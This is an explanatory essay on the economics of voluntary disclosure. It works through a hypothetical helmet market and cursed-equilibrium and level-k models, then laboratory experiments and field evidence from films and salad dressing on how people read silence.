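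Proof can also be useless to a sender because the receiver is flexible enough to take everything she would gain from it. In *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024), a shopper can prove how much she values a product to a monopolist, who then sets the price. If she proves that it is worth $80 to her, he charges $80 and she gains nothing. Ali and colleagues show that in settings like this the equilibria range from full disclosure to none.

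### What an observer can infer from silence

Consider three helmet markets in which half the boxes are blank.

| Why half the boxes are blank | Lowest score printed | Average quality behind blank boxes | Buyers' estimate for a blank box |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of companies have no score | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Every company has a score, but printing it costs 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Every company has a score and can print it for free, but buyers read blank boxes at face value | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

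An observer who sees only the boxes can't tell the second market from the third, because the same companies print the same scores in both. The markets differ in what buyers believe. In the third, they pay for a quality of 0.5 and get 0.25. To show that receivers are naive, an observer has to know both the quality they expect from silent senders and the quality those senders actually have.

Changes over time can help separate the explanations. If helmet quality ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, a printing cost of 0.25 would keep only a quarter of companies silent, while the other two markets would still have half their boxes blank. *Random Disclosure Costs* notes this difference between Verrecchia's model and Jung and Kwon's, but it also notes that the evidence on how uncertainty affects disclosure is mixed.

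Sometimes an observer can prove that a particular sender withheld. Jung and Kwon point to firms that stay silent until investors learn bad news from another source, and then release information showing that things are better than investors fear. In the first helmet market, a company with a score of 0.2 leaves its box blank and gets an estimate of 0.33. If a magazine then reports a defect and the estimate falls to 0.1, the company prints its score. It clearly had the score all along, but the buyers' original estimate was still correct for the average blank box.

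## What happens when receivers take silence at face value

Suppose every helmet company has a score and can print it on the box for free, but a share α of buyers are naive. A naive buyer reads a printed score correctly and keeps her estimate at 1/2 when the box is blank. The rest are sophisticated. They know α, work out which companies leave their boxes blank, and lower their estimates accordingly. The company can't tell the two kinds apart, so it cares about the average estimate across all buyers, as it would if that average set the price.

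### How far disclosure falls short

If companies with scores below t leave their boxes blank, the sophisticated buyers' estimate for a blank box is t/2, and the average across all buyers is

α × 1/2 + (1 − α) × t/2

A company with a score of exactly t must do equally well either way, so this average has to equal t. Solving for t gives

t = α / (1 + α)

| Share of naive buyers (α) | Threshold (t) | Average quality behind blank boxes | Naive buyers' overestimate |
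|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none left blank | none |
| 0.2 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Unraveling still begins, but it stops partway. With half the buyers naive, buyers at first value a blank box at 0.5, so companies above 0.5 disclose. Sophisticated buyers then lower their estimate to 0.25, which brings the average down to 0.375, and companies above 0.375 disclose. The average then falls to 0.344 and 0.336, and it converges to 1/3 because the naive buyers keep their estimate at 0.5.

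Any positive share of naive buyers leaves some companies silent, but a small share leaves only a few silent. If one buyer in a hundred is naive, about one company in a hundred hides its score. Untested companies have a much larger effect, because they raise every buyer's estimate of a blank box, whereas naivety raises only the naive buyer's own estimate. One untested company in a hundred was enough to leave one box in ten blank.

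Even that small effect depends on some companies having scores arbitrarily close to the worst. With five equally likely grades, if only grade 1 companies leave the box blank, naive buyers value a blank box at 3 and the rest value it at 1, for an average of 1 + 2α. A grade 2 company gains by printing its grade as long as α is below 1/2, so up to that point there is an equilibrium in which only the worst grade stays hidden, though naive buyers still overvalue it. Once α reaches 1/3, there is a second equilibrium in which grade 2 stays silent too.

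### Who loses

With α at 0.5, the helmets in blank boxes have an average quality of 1/6, but naive buyers think it is 1/2. If each buyer pays what she thinks a helmet is worth, a naive buyer pays three times the average value of a helmet in a blank box, while a sophisticated buyer pays 1/6, which is right on average. The silent companies collect 1/3 on average, twice what their helmets are worth, and the company with the worst helmet gains the most. The companies that print get what they would have got under full disclosure.

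Milgrom's averaging proof fails here at its second step, because the estimates now average 0.556 across all companies instead of 0.5, and the excess comes entirely from naive buyers.

Sophisticated buyers also lose, because they can't tell a silent company at 0.05 from one at 0.30. Their expected loss, again measured by squared error, is 0.003, but would be zero if everyone were sophisticated. Naive buyers' expected loss is 0.040, only slightly below the 0.042 it would be with no sophisticated buyers in the market. Sophisticated buyers push more companies into printing, but the companies that still hide have worse helmets, and naive buyers overestimate those by more.

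### Cursed equilibrium

Buyers in the model so far infer either everything or nothing from silence. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) allows for people in between. The name comes from the winner's curse, auction winners' tendency to overpay because they don't consider what the lower bids reveal about the prize. A cursed player correctly predicts how often the others take each action, but underestimates how much their actions depend on what they know. The parameter χ (chi) is the weight she puts on there being no connection. In a χ-cursed equilibrium, every player does the best she can given these distorted beliefs. Setting χ to 0 gives the usual equilibrium, and players with χ at 1 learn nothing from what others do.

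In the introductory example of "Cursed Equilibrium," a buyer can get a used car for $1,000. The car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to her and $2,000 to its owner. The owner will sell at that price only if the car is a lemon. A buyer with cursedness χ believes that a car offered for sale is good with probability χ/2, so she values it at $1,500 × χ. If χ is above 2/3, she buys, and every car she buys is worthless.

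For the helmet market, let s(θ) be the probability that a company of quality θ leaves its box blank and S the overall share of blank boxes. After seeing one, a cursed buyer multiplies her prior for each quality by

χ + (1 − χ) × s(θ)/S

Suppose χ is 0.5 and companies below 1/3 are silent. Then s(θ)/S is 3 for those companies and 0 for the rest, so she doubles the weight on qualities below 1/3 and halves the weight on those above. She still gives probability 1/3 to a silent helmet being better than 1/3, which never happens. Her estimate is χ/2 + (1 − χ)t/2, the same expression as before with χ in place of α, so the threshold is

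t = χ / (1 + χ)

Eyster and Rabin derived the mirror image of this result for a politician who wants voters to believe that his last misdeed was long ago. He can give the true date or refuse to answer, and he refuses only if the misdeed was too recent. Their motivating case was a candidate who would say he had not used cocaine in the past 25 years but would not discuss earlier years.

If buyers differ in cursedness, companies' behavior depends only on the average χ. A mix of naive and sophisticated buyers is the special case in which every χ is either 1 or 0. Buyers' losses, however, also depend on how χ is distributed. When every buyer has a χ of 0.5, each estimates 1/3 for a blank box and has an expected loss of 0.012. When half have a χ of 1 and half a χ of 0, companies behave the same way, but the average loss is 0.022. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived as)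 Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) estimated each person's naivety and found most people close to one extreme or the other, which favors the divided population.

Eyster and Rabin suggest that people could know exactly how often companies are silent without knowing which ones if each generation of players sees what earlier players did but not how it turned out for them. Helmet buyers could count blank boxes for years and never learn how well the helmets inside would have protected them. Eyster and Rabin doubt that any such story would justify the intermediate values of χ, and they defend cursed equilibrium mainly as a simple way to explain data.

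Applying cursed equilibrium to disclosure also takes an extra assumption. The formal definition covers only games in which every type of player has the same actions available, but a company with a score of 0.3 can't print 0.9. Eyster and Rabin therefore assumed that the receiver fully believes any statement and is cursed only about silence. If buyers discounted printed scores by the same χ, the marginal company, with score t, would get χ/2 + (1 − χ)t by printing and χ/2 + (1 − χ)t/2 by staying silent. For any χ below 1, these are equal only when t is zero, so full disclosure returns. Withholding is profitable in their model because buyers learn more from a printed score than from a missing one.

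Their definition is also awkward because a cursed player neglects how another player's action depends on that player's private information, but fully understands how it depends on an earlier move that the other player saw and she did not. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extended the concept to games with several stages and required players to choose the best action at each stage, given their beliefs.

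### Limited steps of reasoning

Level-k models describe a different mistake, in which each player thinks everyone else reasons exactly one step less than she does. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, a level-1 player does what is best against level 0, a level-2 player does what is best against level 1, and so on.

If the chain starts with a face-value buyer, each round halves the threshold, so companies that are all at the same level would have a threshold of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 or a later number in the series, and never 1/3. A population with companies at several levels would have several thresholds at once. Among companies with a score of 0.3, those with a threshold of 1/2 would stay silent and those with a threshold of 1/4 would print. In the naive-buyer and cursed models, companies know how buyers react, so they all use the same threshold t, staying silent below it and printing above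 it.

The two accounts also differ on what would surprise buyers. A level-k buyer who expects companies to print scores above 1/2 expects half the boxes to be blank, so she has a reason to reconsider if only a quarter are. Publishing the share of silent companies might therefore help her. It would give a cursed buyer no new information, because she already knows the share but infers too little from it.

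Li and Schipper note that the literature often assumes that level-0 players choose at random, but that naive honest disclosure may be a more natural starting point here. If a level-0 company decides at random whether to print, whatever its score, a blank box reveals nothing about the score, and a level-1 buyer is right, given her beliefs, to estimate 1/2. This is why Jin and colleagues can describe the same naive beliefs as "level-1" or "cursed". If a level-0 company always prints, a level-1 buyer never expects a blank box, and the model doesn't determine what she would infer from one.

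### The same threshold without any naivety

In Dye's model, where each company has a score with probability p and all buyers reason correctly, the threshold was √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). This is the naive-buyer formula with

α = √(1 − p)

A market in which a quarter of companies have no score thus has the same threshold as one in which every company has a score and half the buyers are naive, so companies with scores behave the same way in both. If only 4% of companies have no score, the matching share of naive buyers is 20%.

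| | A quarter of companies have no score | Half the buyers are naive |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score printed | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average estimate for a blank box | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average quality behind blank boxes | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Share of boxes left blank | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Prices don't show why companies stay silent either. The company at the threshold is indifferent between printing its score and leaving the box blank, so the average estimate for a blank box must equal t whatever the reason for the silence. An economist who saw a threshold of 1/3 and assumed that buyers reason correctly would conclude that a quarter of the companies had no score, even though all of them might have one.

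In both markets the printed scores are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The first market has more blank boxes, but unless we know how quality is distributed across all companies, including the silent ones, the extra blank boxes could just as well be extra bad helmets.

An observer who knows how many companies have scores, for instance from the laboratory's records, can tell the explanations apart. Otherwise the observer needs, as before, both the true quality behind blank boxes and what buyers believed about it. Individual beliefs are more informative than the average, which is 1/3 in both markets. In the first market every buyer estimates 1/3, while in the second, half of the buyers estimate 1/2 and the other half 1/6. An experimenter can also fix p at 1, as Jin and colleagues did by telling every sender the true state and letting them disclose it for free. They also asked receivers what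 they believed about the senders' behavior.

### Attention to what is missing

*Disclosure to a Credulous Audience* (Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh, 2004) uses limited attention to explain why people find silence harder to interpret than a statement. Cursedness and level-k reasoning don't explain this difference. People notice events, such as disclosures, more readily than non-events. To read silence correctly, someone has to notice that nothing was disclosed and then work out why, and even an intelligent person may skip one of these steps when she has other things on her mind.

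One of their examples is an experimental antidepressant that the drug company Pfizer praised in its 2001 annual report. Analysts gradually inferred that the company might have dropped it, but confirmation came only in 2004, after journalists asked. An ordinary investor who remembered the annual report and inferred nothing from the silence that followed would have been a naive receiver.

In their model a share w of the audience draws the right conclusion from silence, a share d takes in what the sender discloses, and everyone else keeps their prior estimate. With quality uniform between 0 and 1, the threshold is

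t = (d − w) / (2d − w)

If everyone notices disclosures, d is 1 and the formula reduces to α/(1 + α), where α is 1 − w. Surprisingly, more companies disclose as d falls. Suppose half the audience reads silence correctly. Companies with scores below 1/3 stay silent if everyone notices disclosures, but the threshold drops to 1/4 if only three quarters do, and every company discloses if only half do. A company with a score of 0.2 loses less by disclosing it when many buyers will overlook the number and go on assuming 0.5. Full disclosure was also the result with buyers who were equally cursed about certificates and silence.

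More disclosure does not necessarily make the audience better informed, since buyers who overlook the scores learn nothing from them. Hirshleifer and colleagues show that when people attend more to disclosures than to silence, making them more attentive to silence always brings the audience's average belief closer to the truth, while making them more attentive to disclosures can move it closer or further away.

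They also apply the model to the timing of company news, citing evidence from DellaVigna and Pollet that share prices respond less to earnings announced on a Friday and that companies are much more likely to release bad earnings then. A company that holds back bad news on Tuesday knows that investors will pay little attention when it comes out, so it has less to lose by waiting. The model fits this pattern, but so would managers simply wanting a quiet weekend before facing questions.

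### Does a disclosure law help?

A law that compels disclosure is redundant when all receivers are sophisticated and evidence is free, but not when some are naive. In the market where half the buyers are naive, a law requiring every company to print its score eliminates both groups' losses. If buyers pay their estimates, naive buyers save 1/9 per helmet on average, and all of that money comes from the companies that used to hide their scores. Hirshleifer and colleagues prove a more general result for a single market: whenever people attend more to disclosures than to silence, a rule that lowers the disclosure threshold below its voluntary level makes the audience's average belief more accurate and less optimistic.

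Their measure probably understates the benefit because it is the squared error of the average belief, and individual mistakes partly cancel in an average. When half the buyers are naive, the average belief about a blank box is 1/3, which no individual buyer holds. The squared error of that average is 0.012, while the buyers' individual squared errors average 0.022.

The case for a disclosure law weakens when markets compete for attention. In their second model, each person can follow only one of two markets, and a disclosure in one draws attention from the other. Suppose helmet makers and bicycle-light makers compete for the same buyers, and a disclosure in one market raises its share of attention from 50% to 75% when the other is silent. Without a law, about 30% of companies in each market hide their scores. If a law forces every light maker to disclose, 33% of helmet makers hide theirs,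 because fewer buyers are paying enough attention to helmets to question a missing score. Requiring slightly more disclosure in both markets at once can make beliefs less accurate in each if disclosures draw nearly all the attention, but it improves accuracy if they draw little.

A disclosure law also can't do much for people who don't understand the disclosures. Fishman and Hagerty (2003), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, studied a seller whose disclosures only some customers understand. Earlier analyses had assumed that all customers understand, and found no role for a mandate, because either sellers disclosed voluntarily or nobody wanted them to be forced. Fishman and Hagerty found that if too few customers understand, the seller may stay silent. A mandate then helps the customers who understand, makes no difference to the others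 and harms the seller.

Suppose a helmet is equally likely to be worth $100 or $60, and one customer in five can read the laboratory's report. The others can't tell a good report from a bad one, so they pay up to $80 whether or not the seller publishes it. A seller with a good helmet could publish the report and charge $100, but only one customer in five would buy. He does better charging everyone $80, so he has nothing to gain from publishing.

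Now suppose a law requires the report. The seller of a good helmet still charges $80, and the customers who can read the report get a bargain. The seller of a bad helmet also charges $80 and loses those customers, but he earns more by selling to the other four fifths at that price than by cutting it to $60 for everybody. The customers who can't read the report still pay $80 for helmets worth $80 on average.

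This seems to contradict Hirshleifer and colleagues, in whose model senders disclose more when the audience misses some disclosures. The results differ because their sender benefits from every improvement in the average belief, so a good company gains something from each person who notices its score. A seller who has to post one price for everyone gains nothing from a better opinion among a few customers unless he gives up selling to the rest.

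On their business school's website, Fishman and Hagerty describe a mandate more favorably, saying it benefits some and possibly all customers, and perhaps firms too. In both versions, they expect to find mandatory disclosure where product information is relatively hard to understand.

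## How people read silence in laboratories and markets

A laboratory experiment can measure how naive receivers are because the experimenter knows what silent senders are hiding, pays receivers to guess it, and can make sure that every silent sender could have disclosed.

### A game with five numbers

Jin and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind at Harvard Business School with 324 subjects, mostly undergraduates, and published the final version in 2021. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired the subjects anonymously, drew a number from 1 to 5 for each pair, with every number equally likely, and showed it only to the sender. The sender could report the number or skip, but could not lie. If the sender skipped, the receiver saw a blank message, and the instructions made clear that a blank could only mean the sender had chosen not to report. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps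 of one half.

If the number was b and the guess was a, the payoffs in the experiment's currency were

receiver: 110 − 20 × |b − a|^1.4

sender: 110 − 20 × (5 − a)^1.4

Subjects saw the payoffs in a table. A receiver earned 110 units for an exact guess, 90 if she was off by one and 57 if she was off by two. A guess of 5 earned the sender 110 units, a guess of 3 earned him 57, and a guess of 1 lost him 29, whatever the true number was. Subjects took home $26.60 on average. The game is the five-grade helmet market in another form, so if everyone reasons correctly, only a 1 stays hidden.

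Jin and colleagues varied how they assigned roles and what feedback they gave, and ran three of the four possible combinations. Subjects either kept one role for the whole session or drew a new role at random each round. Between rounds, they either learned nothing or saw the true number, the sender's choice, the receiver's guess and their own payoff.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
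|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 114 | 120 | 90 |
| Senders reporting a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders reporting a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders reporting a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders reporting a 4 | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders reporting a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average guess after a blank | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average true number after a blank | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Overestimate | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

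Unraveling was mostly but not fully complete. Nearly everyone reported a 4 or a 5, and nearly everyone hid a 1. A receiver who inferred nothing from a blank would have guessed 3. Without feedback, the average receiver guessed about 2.25, and so understood that silence was bad news but underestimated how bad it was.

Senders with a 2 were split on whether to report it, and they had little reason to prefer either choice. In both treatments without feedback, the average guess after a reported 2 was only 0.04 below the average guess after a blank. Receivers who saw a reported 2 guessed slightly above 2 on average because a few of them guessed carelessly.

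After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked subjects what they thought the other side had been doing. Without feedback, senders estimated that receivers' average guess after a blank was 2.27 with fixed roles and 2.14 with changing roles, close to the actual averages of 2.24 and 2.28. In every treatment, more than 85% of senders' decisions were consistent with their stated beliefs. Senders therefore hid low numbers because they correctly expected to gain from it.

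Receivers did worse. In the treatments without feedback, they thought senders reported a 2 about 27% of the time, when the true rate was about 42%, and they also underestimated how often senders reported a 3. A receiver who makes this mistake assumes that too many of the senders who left the report blank had a 2 or a 3, and so guesses too high.

Many of these subjects had played both roles, so the difference comes from the task rather than the people. Jin and colleagues suggest that receivers have the harder task because they must think hypothetically. A sender only has to predict the typical guess after a blank, while a receiver has to imagine what a sender would have done with each of the five numbers and then infer which numbers a blank is likely to hide.

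### Other reasons to guess too high

Carelessness accounts for part of the overestimate. In the treatment with fixed roles, Jin and colleagues estimated that 11% of guesses about reported numbers were random. A random guess averages 3, so the same rate of random guessing after a blank would raise the average guess by about 0.14, more than a quarter of the overestimate of 0.51. The contribution is probably somewhat larger, because the estimate excludes five of the 57 receivers, who got most of the reported numbers wrong. But a model with only random guessing and concern for the sender's earnings fitted the guesses after blanks badly, and adding naivety improved the fit substantially.

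A kind receiver might guess high to spare the sender a loss. Jin and colleagues tested this by having 26 students at New York University repeat an earlier guess against a computer, so that no sender's pay depended on it. If kindness had raised the original guesses, the new ones should have been lower, but they were higher by 0.21 on average. The group was too small for that difference to be statistically significant, but the result doesn't support kindness as an explanation. Risk aversion doesn't explain much either. They calculated that even a markedly risk-averse receiver's best guess would be only about 0.06 higher than a risk-neutral one's.

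Jin and colleagues also tested whether receivers did badly because a few cents a round was too little to make them try. Subjects with fixed roles made one more decision at ten times the usual pay, again against a computer that copied earlier play. Receivers had been losing 10.5% of their maximum expected earnings after a blank. With the higher pay they lost 9.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Senders' losses fell significantly, from 5.5% to 3.4%.

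The result held in other samples. Jin and colleagues ran the version with no feedback and changing roles on 212 students at New York University, who guessed 2.08 on average when the true average was 1.63. Another 84 subjects at Harvard, who played with ten numbers instead of five, guessed 3.42 on average after a blank, when the true average was 2.62.

### What feedback changed

Feedback nearly eliminated the overestimate, but not until the last third of the session.

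| Overestimate after a blank | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–15 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Rounds 16–30 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Rounds 31–45 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Receivers with feedback lowered their average guess from 2.19 in the first 15 rounds to 1.50 in the last 15. Senders responded by reporting more, so the true average of the unreported numbers also fell, from 1.90 to 1.46. In the last five rounds, senders reported every 3 and two thirds of the 2s. The figure of 0.03 may make the receivers look slightly more accurate than they were, since they overestimated by 0.10 in those five rounds, although that estimate rests on only 58 guesses.

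Subjects had little practice with blanks in the first thirty rounds, because each was a receiver in only half of them and usually saw a report. The 90 subjects in this treatment saw 675 blanks as receivers, which is seven or eight each over the whole session, or about five each by round 30 if the blanks were spread evenly. So a handful of corrections may be enough, as long as they come immediately and concern the receiver's own guess. Jin and colleagues found that a receiver who learned she had guessed too high lowered her next guess after a blank by much more than a receiver who had guessed too high without learning it.

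Other kinds of experience helped less. Without feedback, subjects who switched between the two roles overestimated almost as much as those who were always receivers. Their guesses fell over time, but so did the hidden numbers, and in the last 15 rounds the guesses were still 0.42 too high.

After round 45, Jin and colleagues also showed the subjects whose roles changed how often senders in their session had reported and hidden each number. Subjects could work out the average hidden number from these figures with simple arithmetic. Among those who had played without feedback, the average guess after a blank was 2.13 in the five rounds before they saw the figures and 2.17 in the five rounds after, when the true average was 1.61. The figures had no significant effect on subjects' guesses or reporting, whether or not they had received feedback earlier.

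This reversed an earlier conclusion. In a summary of the study's first version for the economics site VoxEU, the three economists wrote that publishing disclosure rates improved receivers' guesses and raised disclosure. They recommended publishing the rates as a more realistic policy than telling every customer the true quality after each purchase. The later data don't support that recommendation.

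Subjects who received feedback learned to guess well, but they did not necessarily understand the senders. At the end of the session, they thought senders had reported a 2 only 32% of the time, when the true figure was 50%, a slightly larger error than in the other treatments. They may have learned that a blank means a low number without learning why.

### Experiments with more unraveling, and with less

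If people learn rules that work in one game, they should have trouble when the game changes. Li and Schipper tested this with 372 students at the University of California, Davis, who played 30 rounds and switched between selling and buying. A seller knew the quality of his good, from 1 to 4, and could send any true message about it, including vague ones. The buyer then chose to buy one to four units, and her best choice was always the number equal to the quality. After each round, players saw their own payoffs.

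A buyer who saw only her own payoff could still work out the quality, because no two qualities gave the same payoff for the same purchase. Mistakes were also expensive. A buyer who took the vaguest message ("1, 2, 3 or 4") at face value would buy two units. If the quality was 1, she earned $8 instead of the $14 she would have earned from one unit. However, the experimenters paid each subject for only one randomly chosen round.

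Li and Schipper counted a round as unraveled if the lowest quality in the seller's message was the true one and the buyer bought that many units. In the group that played this game throughout, 76% of rounds unraveled, against about 12% if both players had chosen at random. The rate rose from 68% in the first 15 rounds to 84% in the last 15. These figures seem to fit the theory much better than the Harvard results do, but they include rounds in which the seller had a good product and said so, which are easy for both players.

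Another group played 15 rounds of a simpler game with only two qualities, then 15 rounds of the four-quality game. In the four-quality game, 69% of its rounds unraveled. The first group's rate was 68% in its first 15 rounds, when it had no practice, and 84% by the end. Playing the simpler game first seems to have taught people almost nothing about the harder one.

The number of reasoning steps matters less than the theory suggests. A buyer needs three levels of reasoning when there are two qualities and seven when there are four, but 73% of rounds unraveled in the two-quality game, only five points more than in the four-quality game over the same rounds. Random choices alone would produce a gap that large. Doubling the number of states in the Harvard game also didn't increase the overestimate relative to the scale. Within the four-quality game, however, buyers did worse the more qualities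 a message allowed. They chose correctly 99% of the time after the easiest messages and 59% of the time after the hardest.

Li and Schipper classified 57% of buyers as reasoning at the highest level in the first round. This probably overstates how far the buyers reasoned, because Li and Schipper assign each player the highest level that fits her choices. A buyer who simply assumes the worst makes the same choices as one who has worked through seven levels.

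When Li and Schipper required players to choose consistently across all 30 rounds, 62% of buyers but only 15% of sellers reached the top level of reasoning. In the Harvard experiment by Jin and colleagues, senders looked more sophisticated than receivers. The two studies judge senders differently. Jin and colleagues compared senders' choices with what receivers actually did, so hiding a low number from a naive receiver counted as a good choice. Li and Schipper compared sellers' choices with what a seller would do if everyone reasoned fully, so a seller who profits from naive buyers can score badly.

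Competition among receivers may help unraveling. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), in *Theories and Tests of "Blind Bidding" in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, let a seller decide whether to disclose the quality of an asset before several buyers bid for it. The prices and quality of undisclosed assets both fell, as the theory predicts. Jin and colleagues caution that people also make mistakes specific to auctions, which makes it hard to say what drove the disclosures.

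Disclosure can also fall short when no receiver is naive. In *Privacy Concerns, Voluntary Disclosure of Information, and Unraveling* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2015), several subjects played workers who could reveal their productivity, and a computer played the employer, following a fixed strategy. Few workers disclosed. Because the computer could not make mistakes, the shortfall must have come from the workers, who may not have realized that silence would hurt them or may have disliked revealing personal information. The Harvard experimenters avoided this personal framing by calling the roles "S Player" and "R Player" and the state a "secret number".

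Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, studied games in which the sender wanted a high guess in some states and a low guess in others. Receivers had to work out which state a sender would most want to hide, since it was not always the lowest, and some still managed to be skeptical.

### When the receiver would rather not know

Receivers in all these experiments had only money as a reason to prefer one answer over another. A patient reading a clinic's brochure, or a student whose adviser calls her work "promising," has other reasons to prefer one. Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, tested whether people are less skeptical when the skeptical conclusion is unpleasant.

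The 464 subjects, mostly students in Berlin, first took a 15-question intelligence test. Half then became senders and half receivers, and each played ten rounds without feedback. For some receivers, the secret number was the rank of their own test score, from 1 (best) to 5, in a group with four randomly chosen people who had taken the test earlier. For the others, it was a rank among random numbers. The senders saw the number but didn't know what it represented, so they had no reason to be tactful.

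Hagenbach and Saucet also varied what the sender wanted. Some senders earned more when the receiver guessed a high number, which meant a bad result if she was guessing her own rank. These senders gained by making her think she did badly, so a skeptical receiver would read a vague message as the best rank it allowed. The other senders earned more when the receiver guessed a low number. They gained by flattering her, so a skeptical receiver would assume the worst rank the message allowed. If such a sender told her that she ranked "first, second or third", she should have concluded that she was third.

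They scored each guess that followed a vague message on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the fully skeptical guess and 0 is the opposite end of the range the message allows. A receiver who took the message at face value would guess the middle of the range and score 0.5.

| Average skepticism | Rank among random numbers | Own rank in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Skepticism means believing the best rank allowed | 0.64 | 0.69 |
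| Skepticism means believing the worst rank allowed | 0.58 | 0.47 |

When skepticism implied that they had done badly in the test, receivers were on average no more skeptical than someone who took every message at face value. The drop from 0.58 to 0.47 was statistically significant, but the rise from 0.64 to 0.69 when skepticism was flattering was not. People seem to have relaxed their skepticism when it reflected badly on them, without increasing it much when it was flattering.

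Receivers with higher test scores were more skeptical, and the effect is about as large as the difference in skepticism associated with solving five or six more of the 15 questions. Hagenbach and Saucet checked whether receivers were less skeptical simply because they already had a high opinion of themselves, which could be reasonable if they had evidence for it. They had asked receivers beforehand how well they thought they had done, and the answers did not explain the lower skepticism.

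Skepticism fell furthest when the implied rank was fourth or fifth. That comparison is less well controlled than the main one, because messages that imply a very bad rank also tend to be longer and therefore harder to interpret.

Higher pay for accuracy did not measurably improve receivers' performance in the Harvard experiment, while a personal interest in the answer made the Berlin receivers perform worse. The Berlin subjects got no feedback, so we can't tell from that experiment whether feedback would have taught them to accept bad news.

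### Films and salad dressings

Sellers outside the laboratory often stay silent too. Jin and colleagues mention restaurants that did not post their hygiene grades until the law required it, and universities that publicized only the rankings in which they did well. Some of this silence may be innocent. Hagenbach and Saucet report that King and Wallin (1991) and Dickhaut and colleagues (2003) both found in the laboratory that unraveling fails more often when the sender is less likely to have any information, as theory predicts. Two markets give better evidence because researchers can partly observe both what sellers hid and how customers responded.

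Film studios usually show a film to critics before it opens but sometimes withhold it until the day of release, which the industry calls a cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, found that studios do this with their weaker films and that moviegoers do not fully infer the lower quality. Films that opened cold earned more at the American box office than films of similar quality that critics had reviewed in advance.

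Audience naivety explains this better than the possibility that studios had nothing to disclose. A studio with a finished film always has something to show, and screening it for critics costs little. Critics review the film once it is out, so its quality eventually becomes public, and early ticket sales reflect what audiences expected. If audiences discounted unreviewed films correctly, those films would earn about what their quality justified.

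The comparison has a weakness because studios choose which films to withhold. They may pick horror films or comedies whose fans would go whatever the critics wrote. Such films would earn more than others with the same ratings even if no moviegoer were naive. A 2013 paper by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo shows how to use the release data to separate equilibrium behavior from limited reasoning.

Moviegoers don't learn what a missing review means, even though they find out how good a film is within two hours, sooner than almost any other buyer. A subject in the Harvard experiment had the blank space in front of her when she guessed, and the computer corrected her guess a moment later. A disappointed moviegoer would have to remember that she had seen no reviews and connect their absence with the film's quality. Hirshleifer and colleagues' point about attention applies here, since a missing review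 is easy to overlook.

The evidence from salad dressing is harder to interpret. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared US sales before and after nutrition labels became mandatory in the 1990s. Makers of low-fat dressings had already labeled their products, while most makers of fattier ones had not. Once labels were required, the fattiest dressings lost sales.

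This shows that unraveling was incomplete, because shoppers who took a missing label to mean the most fat possible would have learned nothing bad from the law. It doesn't show that they were naive. Even if shoppers had judged the unlabelled dressings correctly on average, they would have learned from the new labels which ones were worse than average and switched to better ones. A cleaner test is whether the previously unlabelled dressings lost sales as a group, which we would not expect if shoppers had judged them correctly on average.

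The low cost of labelling is a better argument against innocent silence. Manufacturers know their own recipes, so few could have lacked the information. In the helmet market, half the companies stay silent only if printing costs a quarter of the difference in value between the best helmet and the worst, and adding a few numbers to a bottle that already has a label must cost far less than that. Naivety is therefore the more likely explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than for films. The law may also have made shoppers pay more attention to fat, in which case sales of the fattiest dressings would have fallen regardless of what shoppers had previously inferred from missing labels.

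### How large the error is

Cursedness offers a common scale for the laboratory results. The face-value average in the five-number game is 3, so for a receiver with cursedness χ,

average guess = 3χ + (1 − χ) × (true average after a blank)

Solving this for χ gives one value for each group in the studies by Jin and colleagues. The face-value average in the ten-number game is 5.5.

| Subjects | Average guess after a blank | True average | Implied χ |
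|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, no feedback, fixed roles | 2.24 | 1.73 | 0.40 |
| Harvard, no feedback, changing roles | 2.28 | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| New York University, no feedback | 2.08 | 1.63 | 0.33 |
| Harvard, ten numbers, no feedback | 3.42 | 2.62 | 0.28 |
| Harvard, feedback, rounds 1–15 | 2.19 | 1.90 | 0.27 |
| Harvard, feedback, rounds 16–30 | 1.90 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Harvard, feedback, rounds 31–45 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 0.02 |

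These figures count careless guesses as naivety, so they are somewhat too high. Jin and colleagues' estimates, which separate carelessness from naivety, are consistent with these figures but much less precise. Without feedback, the weight on naive beliefs could be from about 3% to almost 60%, and with feedback it is at most 14%. A naive share of around a third without feedback is a reasonable summary, but it comes from students at two American universities playing versions of one game.

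In the helmet market with a continuous range of quality, a χ between 0.3 and 0.4 would leave 23% to 29% of companies silent. With five grades, companies with grade 2 can stay silent in equilibrium if χ is at least a third. In the Harvard experiment, more senders reported a 2 where feedback brought χ below a third.

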